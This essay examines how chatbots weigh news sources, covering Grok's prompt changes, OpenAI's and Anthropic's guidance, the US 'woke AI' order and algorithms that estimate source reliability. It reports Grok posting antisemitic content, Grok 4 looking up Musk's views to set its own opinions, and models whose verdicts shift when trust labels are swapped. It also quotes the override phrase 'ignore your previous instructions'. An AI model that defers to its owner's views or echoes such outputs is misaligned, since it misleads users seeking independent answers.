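| February | Ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | None reported |
| May | Don't defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | The line about South Africa, soon removed |
| 6–7 July | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Permission to be "politically incorrect" |
| 11 July | Don't blindly trust secondary sources such as mainstream media | Instruction to act more independently |
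| 15 July | Don't trust outside sources about Grok itself | Permission to be "politically incorrect" restored on X |

xAI's stated aim throughout was a chatbot that is politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". The early July instruction is easier to defend on those terms than its critics allowed. It covered viewpoints and not factual reporting, and a model that treats a columnist's opinion of a tax cut as slanted will often be right. Other developers' models also tend to choose articles that carry a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, even when researchers have swapped the names. But the instruction didn't tell Grok how far to discount the media, in which direction they were biased, or what to rely on instead.

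### What changed in Grok's answers

A user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted. The instruction could have contributed. Think tanks aren't usually counted as media, so a model that discounts newspapers' opinions may give a think tank's more weight by comparison, even though the think tank also has a political aim. But this is only one answer, and Grok might have given it under the old prompt too.

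According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters ran a more systematic test. They used xAI's interface for programmers to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate Grok's earlier behaviour, they placed the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates before the questions.

By the 11 July version, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but they still leaned left on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI sells businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. That version answered the same questions much more neutrally, roughly as ChatGPT and Gemini did.

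This is good evidence that the prompts as a whole moved Grok to the right. It is much weaker evidence for the effect of the instructions on sources, because the early July update also gave Grok permission to be politically incorrect. That permission alone could have changed Grok's answers about immigration, for example, even if Grok trusted newspapers as much as before.

After the early July update, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. The 11 July prompt apparently no longer allowed Grok to be politically incorrect, but it told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok's answers moved further right. For example, on 8 July Grok said there are "potentially infinite" genders, but on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there are two.

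So the permission to be politically incorrect probably wasn't the whole cause. But the 11 July prompt also included an instruction to act more independently, and a model might take that as encouragement to disagree with conventional opinion whatever its sources.

Anyone with access to the prompts could separate these effects by testing four versions of the early July prompt: with both lines, with only the line about media bias, with only the line about political incorrectness, and with neither. If answers moved right when the media line was added, with or without the other line, that would be much better evidence that Grok's view of its sources mattered. The Times instead compared whole prompts from particular dates.

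In earlier experiments, simply telling a model not to be biased by outlets' names had little effect or made the preference stronger. xAI's instruction might work better because it gives the model a direction in which to adjust its judgment. Song and colleagues' note that a disfavoured shop was usually cheap also did this, and it weakened the models' preference for the shop's rival. But as with that note, the assumption xAI's instruction introduces may also be wrong.

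It is hard to say which of Grok's answers to one test question was better. The reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the early July prompt, it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. But the June answer that annoyed Musk was about how deadly the violence was, and one side could commit more attacks while the other killed more people. Grok may have changed its sources, its measure of violence or both, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the figures behind each answer.

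### Searching for Musk's opinions

xAI introduced a new model, Grok 4, in the same month. Users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. When asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok 4 searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". It ran similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

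Grok 4's prompt did not instruct it to search for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the prompt instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the behaviour, thought that Grok probably knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and inferred that his views were relevant. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with them.

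The wording of the question also mattered. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 cited a range of sources and made tables of arguments for and against. If it had consistently treated Musk as an expert on the Middle East, that would probably have affected both answers. Instead, it seems to have treated him as a source on what its own opinion should be.

xAI agreed that this was wrong for a truth-seeking AI. On 15 July it added a line requiring Grok's answers to come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that a fix to the underlying model was on the way.

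Grok 4 had a similar problem when users asked for its surname. It doesn't have one, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about the Hitler incident and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) published the instruction xAI wrote in response, which told the model not to trust third-party sources on the web or X about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching there for such questions.

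This instruction applies to a single subject, unlike the instructions about the media. It makes sense for a question about Grok's surname, because posts about Grok often repeat something Grok wrote, and a model that counts them as independent reports will treat its own mistakes as confirmed. But the instruction also covers Grok's behaviour. If a user asks what Grok posted about Hitler in July 2025, good newspapers are a better source than the model, but a model that followed the instruction strictly wouldn't consult them.

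### Prompts and post-training

xAI could react so quickly because a system prompt is only text. The developer edits a file, and the model reads the new version at the start of the next conversation. xAI changed its instructions at least three times between 6 and 15 July. It could undo a mistake just as fast, though a single employee could also make one without anyone checking.

Post-training takes longer because it changes the model's parameters. The developer has to prepare examples or ratings, train the model on them, and test whether its behaviour has changed in other ways. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a long document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training data. Claude could therefore write thousands of examples based on one sentence about weighing evidence,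 without mentioning the constitution in any of them.

The two methods also differ in what outsiders can find out. A published prompt shows what the developer asked for, and anyone with access to the model can test a particular line by running the model with and without it. Nobody can identify a preference for Reuters just by looking at a model's parameters. To find out whether post-training caused the preference, researchers need the model from before and after that training, as they had for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Companies that keep their models private rarely release both versions.

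Prompts also change some behaviors more easily than others. xAI's prompts shifted Grok's answers on the economy more easily than its answers on abortion, and the instruction to look for sources on all sides didn't stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's posts. The new prompt wording of 15 July was a quick repair, and the promised fix to the model would still have to change the behavior itself.

### Which prompts the public can see

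Even xAI's published prompts weren't a complete record. When xAI explained the antisemitic posts, it blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its staff were copying them by hand. The missing line is also a reason for caution about the Times's test, because the reporters could recreate Grok's past behaviour only as well as their copies of the prompts allowed.

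xAI has continued to offer a public collection of prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary written about a year after xAI created the collection, lists instructions for the main chat assistant, the bot on X and a feature that summarises in-depth searches. Since xAI has changed its prompts so often, the wording from July 2025 is a poor guide to what Grok reads today.

Other developers disclosed less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that Google and OpenAI didn't disclose the system prompts for their leading models. Meta didn't disclose the prompt for its own chatbot either. But anyone can download Meta's Llama models or DeepSeek's models and run them with a different prompt, so a company that uses them can write its own instructions about sources.

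A published prompt can also omit the instructions most relevant to how a model judges sources. The Institute cites a report by Willison that one published prompt, apparently Anthropic's, left out the descriptions of the model's tools. A developer might well put its advice on choosing between search results in the search tool's description.

### OpenAI's rules on reliable sources

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that explains how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version includes a section on taking an objective point of view. On factual questions, the models should use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should normally explain the relevant laws and views without taking a side. But they should clearly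 say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

The section doesn't define "reliable source", give examples or refer to anyone's ratings. A model that OpenAI has trained to follow it will presumably use the idea of reliability it learned from its training text, including any mistakes. If the model wrongly rates the Daily Mail as more reliable than the Sun, an instruction to use reliable sources won't correct that mistake.

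When people disagree, OpenAI wants the model to describe significant views, especially those with support from reliable sources, and to give them space according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". The more widely accepted view usually has better evidence, but not always. Soon after the trial that overturned the advice to keep peanuts away from babies, the old advice was probably still more widely accepted, even though the new advice had better evidence. OpenAI lets the model decide whether acceptance or evidence should count for more.

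OpenAI also warns against false balance. If there is no valid opposing view, the model should give a plain answer. In one example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square. The good answer describes the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if it describes only the square's history and cultural importance. A model might give that kind of answer if it had learned mostly from official Chinese text.

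Most of these rules are defaults that other people can change. In OpenAI's example, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the company's customers may not know about the instruction. A company could presumably also tell the model to favour one party's newspapers, unless this deceived people in a way that OpenAI's usage policies forbid. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, its own product, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that would stop users from forming informed opinions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use its own system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Users who can't see those messages have to take much of this on trust.

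OpenAI also gives no authority to text that a model finds on web pages or receives from other programs, so the model shouldn't follow instructions in that text, such as "ignore your previous instructions". The model can still believe facts it finds there. The rule doesn't cover how much to believe them, though it is easy to mistake for guidance on source trust.

OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including a reorganisation on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a part on how past conversations and other context should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar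 to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision by arguing that smarter models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Conflicts between sources are often such situations, because no rule can list every pair of reports that might disagree. The new guidance on context could also affect which sources a model chooses. If a model learns from past conversations that a user is a Republican, it might start choosing outlets that Republicans like. That would help a user who wanted a conservative's view of a court ruling, but not one who wanted to know what the court had decided.

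A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI tested how well its models complied with the Spec as a whole, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. These scores cover everything from safety to the quality of the work, so they don't show how well the models followed the rules on sources.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, is the company's final authority on how Claude should behave. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules for action. The difference affects how each company writes about sources. OpenAI's guidance begins with reliable sources and scientific support, while Anthropic asks Claude to hold beliefs as confidently as the evidence and reasoning justify, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

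Anthropic therefore gives Claude more explicit permission to disagree with an institution. That would help when official advice is out of date or two agencies disagree, as they did on glyphosate. But a model may overrate its own reading of the evidence. Most official bodies know more about their subject than a chatbot can learn from a few search results. Pradhan and Goley also found that impossible statistics could sway Claude Opus 4.5 when the source sounded careful.

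The constitution also asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites, again without listing them. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's position is similar. Both companies leave the model to decide whether a question is contested or settled, and that decision depends heavily on which sources the model believes. A model that trusts only sources from one side may treat a contested question as settled.

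Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. It promises to report where Claude falls short, for example in the documents it publishes with new models.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, shortly after the changes to Grok, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy:

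- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

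The order covers government purchases, so a developer can sell other customers whatever model it likes. But agencies' requirements may affect the public models too if a company would rather not maintain separate versions for government and the public.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo by the White House budget director, Vought (2025), explained how agencies should apply the order. Agencies had to put the two principles into new contracts at once, and into existing ones where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too, and it expires after two years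 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on carrying out the memo.

At a minimum, agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users and a way to send feedback. None of these has to mention sources. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, particularly those that tell the model what to do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask about training that affects how factual the answers are and features that make the model cite its sources. An agency that asked for all of this would learn more about how a model treats sources than most of the public can. However, Vought advises agencies not to demand a model's parameters if they can avoid it.

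Neither principle identifies a reliable source, so agencies have to interpret them. The two can also conflict. Vought mentions tests that compare answers to pairs of politically opposed prompts, such as requests for the best case for each party's tax plan. These tests work well for arguments but badly for factual questions, such as which side's violence has killed more people, because an accurate answer may favour one side.

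The word "intentionally" in the neutrality principle matters most for source trust. A developer whose model learned from its training text to prefer left-leaning outlets didn't necessarily intend that preference. Licensing NewsGuard's ratings or telling a model that the media are biased is a deliberate choice, and a critic can argue that it is also partisan. A developer that publishes its prompt could reply that users can readily see the judgment. The principle therefore seems riskier for a company that corrects learned preferences with source ratings than for one that leaves them alone, even if the correction makes the model more accurate. The truth-seeking principle doesn't depend on intent, so an agency could still object to inaccurate answers whatever caused them.

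It is hard to tell how much the order has changed the models. In November 2025, Anthropic publicised its work on making Claude politically even-handed, after David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Fortune (2025) linked the announcement to this pressure, but noted that Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, more than a year before the order.

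## Should developers set source trust explicitly?

Under the US order on "woke AI", a developer seems to take less risk by leaving a learned preference alone than by correcting it. But an uncorrected model still ranks its sources, and that ranking comes from other people, most of whom didn't know they were contributing to it.

| Case | Who shaped the ranking | Can outsiders see it? | Can a source appeal? |
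|---|---|---|---|
| Trust learned in training | Millions of writers, and the developer who chose the corpus and its filters | Only by testing the model | No |
| Scripted news in China | A government | Rarely, because most copies no longer show their origin | No |
| NewsGuard | A company's journalists | The criteria are public, but the full database is for customers | Yes, to NewsGuard |
| Wikipedia's list | Volunteer editors | Yes, with the discussions behind it | Yes, in a new discussion |
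| Grok's prompts | A developer, and twice a single employee | Mostly | Not formally, though public complaints led to changes |

An outlet can only dispute a rating it knows about, so the least visible ratings are the hardest to appeal. Visibility doesn't make a rating accurate, though, and NewsGuard's critics still reject its ratings even though they can read its criteria.

### Leaving trust to training

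Few people, if any, argue outright that developers should leave source trust to training, although OpenAI and Anthropic largely do so when they tell their models to prefer good sources without saying which ones are good. The best argument for this approach is that if a company with hundreds of millions of users keeps a list of trusted outlets, politicians will try to get names added or removed, as the FTC's dispute with NewsGuard suggests. Trust learned from the writing of millions of people has no editor for politicians to pressure. It also covers small outlets that no professional has rated.

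The scripted Chinese news is the hardest case for this view, because a government affected models' answers without contacting any developer. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, concludes that authoritarian governments' investments in state-run media are producing results in the age of AI. Even if nobody deliberately controls how models rank sources, whoever publishes the most text can still influence the ranking greatly.

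A defender of leaving trust to training could reply that a list of trusted outlets wouldn't have helped much, because most of the matching text wasn't on known government or news sites. A developer could look for coordinated wording and remove the copies without ranking any outlet. That is a good reply, but a developer who does this is no longer leaving trust entirely to training. Removing copies also doesn't help a newspaper that models wrongly distrust, and the newspaper has nobody to complain to.

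### Adopting outside ratings

An argument for setting source trust explicitly is that developers can use professional ratings, such as those NewsGuard sells to AI developers. A professional rater publishes its criteria, asks the outlet for comment and changes the score if the outlet improves. Developers who use the scores don't have to judge thousands of sites themselves, and when the rater corrects a score, the correction reaches every system that uses it. Combining several raters, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks.

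It is simplest to apply a source's reliability rating in the search software. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies a document's relevance by its source's reliability. A source rated near zero therefore almost never reaches the top of the results, even if it has the only page that answers the question.

Developers can also show the model a source's trust rating, but the model may misuse it. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models 1,584 claims with evidence from the web or scientific abstracts. Most sources had a label of high, medium or low trust, based partly on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence or the sources' names. They think labels should affect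 how confident a model is and whether it asks for more evidence, but that the verdict should depend only on the evidence.

The models' confidence and requests for evidence nearly always moved in the right direction. But changing the labels also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, and up to half of those from Veri-R1, a small model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking. For instance, two figures from the US immigration agency's website supported the claim that it had removed thousands of gang members. When the site's label fell from high to low, a Qwen3 model's verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough information".

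A change to suspending judgment seems defensible, because a reader who learns that the only source is unreliable has a reason to do the same. Su and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably want this. Switches between "supported" and "refuted", which made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts in their main test, are harder to defend. Most of one model's switches came when every high label in the evidence changed to low at once, which is a reason to doubt the evidence but not to believe the opposite.

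Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on fact-checking raised its rate of changed verdicts in the main test from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the training never rewarded it for using the labels. The researchers then trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels exchanged, keeping the correct verdict the same. This reduced the changes by 7% to 35% in four of six tests of a 4-billion-parameter model, but had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

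Supporters of outside ratings can reasonably argue that these results show a fault in the models, not the ratings. A developer could also apply the ratings to the search results before passing them to the model. The model then couldn't misread the labels, but users wouldn't learn from its answer if the ratings had removed half the evidence.

### Weighing evidence and track records

A source's reputation can be wrong, and many sources have none. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) make both points in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, against systems that label documents by their sources' reputation. They prefer to estimate reliability from what each source has said. This approach fits Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree.

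Goldman's five kinds of evidence are a useful guide to what a model could use to judge a source. He thinks the best may be a track record. A layperson can't check an expert's reasoning, but can often check a prediction later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city on that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

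Goldman admits that a juror can't look up the track records of rival expert witnesses, but a model with access to an archive could. For example, it could compare what two newspapers wrote about a bank's finances in March with what the bank's administrators reported in June. It would need the dates of the articles, and a newspaper's accuracy about banks would be weak evidence of its accuracy about health.

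Interests are also fairly easy to look up when a source discloses them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model that reads the funding statement can take the sponsor into account. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

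A model can use experts' arguments better than most laypeople can, because on some subjects it can check them itself, for example by verifying a proof or recalculating a confidence interval. Where it can't, it could follow Goldman's suggestion and see which expert answers the other's objections, though he warns that a quick, smooth answer may only be a sign of debating skill. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, an analyst's careful-sounding style influenced models in much the same way.

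Credentials and the number of experts on each side are the easiest evidence for a model to collect and to misread. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, because it means other experts accept the holder's methods and basic beliefs. If those experts share a mistake, the credential can be a sign that the holder shares it too. He also says he wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them, since a smaller group can be more reliable and its members more independent of each other.

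*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can dependably reach better-justified beliefs by judging experts' reliability. Even if that is right about people, a model can check far more of a source's past claims than a person has time to check.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) turned this idea into a working method. A site is accurate if its facts are true, but a program that can't check the facts directly has to judge them by which sites state them. The program therefore starts with a guess about every site's accuracy, such as 80%, then alternates between estimating which facts are true and updating its estimate of each site's accuracy.

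In one step, it calculates how likely each answer is to be true, using Bayes' rule and these probabilities:

P(site gives the true answer) = A

P(site gives one particular false answer) = (1 − A) ÷ n

Here A is the site's accuracy and n is the number of possible false answers. In the other step, it sets each site's accuracy to the average probability that the site's answers are true. Then it repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

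Suppose three sites describe a bridge, and the questions are yes/no, so n is 1. Sites A and B both say it was built before 1900 and is made of iron. Site C denies both claims. Site A also says the bridge carries trains, which C denies and B doesn't mention.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it was built before 1900 | | 80% | 96% |
| Probability that it is made of iron | | 80% | 96% |
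| Probability that it carries trains | | 50% | 84% |
| Accuracy of site A | 80% | 70% | 92% |
| Accuracy of site B | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Accuracy of site C | 80% | 30% | 8% |

In round 1, the odds that the bridge is made of iron are (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), which is 4 to 1, or 80%. The trains are a tie because A and C start with equal accuracy. A's new accuracy is the average of 80%, 80% and 50%, which is 70%, and C's is the average of 20%, 20% and 50%, which is 30%. In round 2, A's higher accuracy breaks the tie in its favour, even though the program was given no information about the sites' reputations.

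Dong and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. Extraction errors were far more common than errors on the pages. For example, a program might conclude that a company's president is a citizen of the company. The method therefore also estimates how reliable each extraction program is, so that a site doesn't lose trust because a program misread it. The researchers scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites.

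The scores had almost no relationship to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's prominence in the web's network of links. The researchers checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

However, the method only scores simple facts, such as a person's nationality. It can't score how a site chooses which true stories to run. Some sites also get high scores for trivia. For example, a site about Hindi films can be right thousands of times by stating that each film is in Hindi.

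The method also worked much better when the researchers set each site's starting accuracy by comparing the site with Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of giving every site 80%. This result probably overstates the improvement, because more than half of their answer key also came from Freebase. Still, it suggests that a method based on evidence can benefit from starting with a trusted reference, which someone has to choose.

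### How copying defeats the method

If two more sites, D and E, copy everything from C, three sites support each of C's answers and the calculation goes badly wrong. After round 1, the program gives C, D and E an accuracy of 85% and A only 15%. After round 2, it assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to C being right about everything. The second round makes the mistake worse because the copies now have high accuracy scores from agreeing with each other.

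Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, had published a correction in 2009. It relies on the fact that there is usually one right answer but many wrong ones, so independent sites seldom make the same mistake. Suppose that sites are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. The probability that two sites give the same wrong answer is then

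0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0004 if they are independent

(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.16 if one copies the other

Two sites are about 400 times more likely to share a mistake if one copies the other, but only 1.2 times more likely to share a correct answer, so a shared correct answer is very weak evidence of copying.

A shared wrong answer to a yes/no question is weak evidence of copying, because any two wrong sites will agree. But if the sites also gave dates and measurements, the program could probably identify D and E as copiers. It would then count D's vote as 0.2, the probability that D found the answer independently, and E's as 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the probability that E copied neither C nor D.

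| After two rounds | Three sites | D and E copy C | Copies discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it was built before 1900 | 96% | 0.03% | 91% |
| Probability that it is made of iron | 96% | 0.03% | 91% |
| Probability that it carries trains | 84% | 0.1% | 77% |

The researchers tested the correction on 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book, and checked the results against the covers of 100 computer science books. A plain vote among the bookshops gave the right authors for 71% of the books. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised this to 79%, and also correcting for copying raised it to 87%. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most weren't especially good, and a vote among those ten alone was right for only 58% of the books.

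In a simulation with 25 honest sources, 1,000 sites that only copied a false claim couldn't get it accepted, but four sites could if they gave correct answers on everything else and copied only 80% of the time. It took more than 700 sites of this second kind to falsify five facts. So the correction works well against a crude network of copies but poorly against one that is accurate on everything except a single claim. Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers could form a network of the second kind.

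The correction also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to compare sites in pairs. In 2015, Dong and colleagues described copy detection across billions of web pages as an open problem. Articles reworded by language models have since made copying harder to detect.

### Search systems that estimate reliability

Hwang and colleagues built a similar calculation into a system that searches documents and answers questions. Before anyone uses the system, a model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. The system takes a vote, scores each source by how often it agreed with the result, and votes again with

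weight = N × reliability − 1

where N is the largest possible number of different answers. A source that only guesses among N answers would be right 1 time in N, so its weight is zero.

In one example, the system was asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources said November 2018 and one said November 2017. A simple majority vote gave 2018, but the system had estimated the two sources' reliability at 26% and 32% and the third's at 89%, so it correctly chose 2017. With 1,000 sources, the system answered correctly 76.8% of the time when it consulted only the four most reliable sources with relevant information, compared with 78.0% when it consulted all of them. Using only four sources also cut the text to process by 99%.

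Most of these sources were artificial. In a test on real sources, the researchers used Google News and GPT-4o-mini to check claims by two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. The method estimated the politicians' reliability at 17.5% and 53.9%, close to the 16.5% and 60.6% implied by verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It estimated 66.0% for the X account, compared with a true figure of 73.8%.

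These estimates are good, but the test was fairly easy. Fact-checkers had already investigated the politicians' claims, and some of their articles were probably in the search results. PolitiFact also chooses which claims to check, so 16.5% is weak evidence of how often that politician is right in general. Hwang and colleagues accept that their method would work poorly on specialised subjects, where there is less to compare, and that it would react too slowly if hackers took over a reliable account.

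Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, add feedback from users. Their system links documents that share a source, support each other or contradict each other. It then looks for trust scores between 0 and 1 that keep this total as small as possible:

sum of w(a − b)² over linked pairs that should have similar trust

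\+ sum of w(a + b − 1)² over pairs that contradict each other

\+ λ × sum of (a − rating)² over documents that users have rated

Here a and b are documents' trust scores, w is the system's confidence in the link, and λ sets how much users' ratings count. A thumbs-down on one document therefore lowers the scores of similar documents and raises those of documents that contradict it. The effect weakens with each further link.

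Li and Chen report that this improved both the choice of documents and the answers, even when the feedback was sparse or partly wrong. But in two of their three datasets the documents had no real sources, so Li and Chen invented some and assigned the true and false documents to separate ones. One rating could then reveal a lot about all the documents from the same source. Real outlets publish both true and false reports, and users may give a thumbs-down to an accurate article they dislike.

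Instead of setting source trust explicitly, a developer could ask the model which documents to trust, but this barely helped in a small trial described in *ConflictScore* (2026). Asking gpt-oss-20b to judge the documents before it rewrote its answers raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 85.03 to 85.19.

Coordinated copying is the most damaging case for all the methods that learn from agreement, and the best response is still to detect the copies. These methods also have no basis for judging a new site that is the only one reporting a story. It would be honest for the model to admit that it doesn't know, but a reader deciding whether to leave town before a flood would rather hear that the only report comes from the local fire service.

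### Showing sources and letting users choose

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* argues that users may need controls to adjust or override a model's source preferences, so that its answers match their own judgments about whom to trust. Larry Sanger's proposal for competing Wikipedia articles is similar in spirit. People already choose their newspapers, and it isn't obvious why a technology company should choose their sources for them. With such controls, users could turn NewsGuard's ratings on or off, depending on whether they trust them.

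Openness would also help with many of the failures described so far. A chatbot that names the group behind a lookalike local newspaper gives readers most of what they need to judge it. Goldman ends his paper by asking what kinds of intermediary could help laypeople trust experts for good reasons rather than blindly, and a chatbot that explained its choice of sources could be one.

Vaccines are a hard case for letting users choose sources. Suppose a parent trusts only sites that say a vaccine is dangerous, and sets the chatbot to use only those sites. The chatbot will then confidently give a false answer, and the child bears the risk. Even without such a setting, telling a model that it was a Republican or a Democrat changed its ratings of outlets. In Loru and colleagues' study, the volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, which is another reason to doubt that most users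 would choose well.

One reply is to limit the setting to opinions and priorities. Users could choose whose views they hear about, while the model would still use its best evidence for facts such as dates, doses and vote counts. This works well for opinion and commentary. It is harder on subjects where people disagree about which questions are factual, because someone at the company would have to decide which ones are.

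Showing users a model's sources is a more modest proposal than letting them choose the sources, and the vaccine example is less of a problem for it. But a model can only show sources it read while answering, not the sources of claims it learned in training.

### When everyone asks the same few models

Asking a second chatbot is less useful than opening a second newspaper, because models tend to trust the same sources. In Yang and Menczer's audit, the models' ratings of news sites agreed much more with each other than with experts' ratings. Song and colleagues found similar agreement among 12 models in live searches. For ten of the 12 sites that appeared most often, no model preferred the site while another avoided it.

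Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of wrongly trusting a particular hoax site. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three trust it is 0.1%. If they learned about the site from the same text, that chance could be close to 10%, and a user who checks all three and finds that they agree will become more confident in the hoax. Someone who finds a way to fool one model may also be able to fool the others with it.

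Song and colleagues suggest that models' mistaken preferences could also get stronger if the models' selections become training data, leaving other sites overlooked even when their results are equally good.

Shared sources aren't new. Newspapers have long printed the same wire stories, and most people already find web pages through a single search engine. A shared error can also be quicker to fix than a thousand separate ones, if somebody notices it.

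Outside ratings could lead different chatbots to make similar errors. A mistaken NewsGuard score might now cost a small newspaper some advertising, but if every chatbot used that score to filter its search results, many readers would never see the paper. Errors from evidence-based methods would vary more if developers used different archives and search engines, and less if they all started from the same reference database. User settings could make errors vary more than either approach, but only if people changed them, and most would probably keep the developer's defaults.
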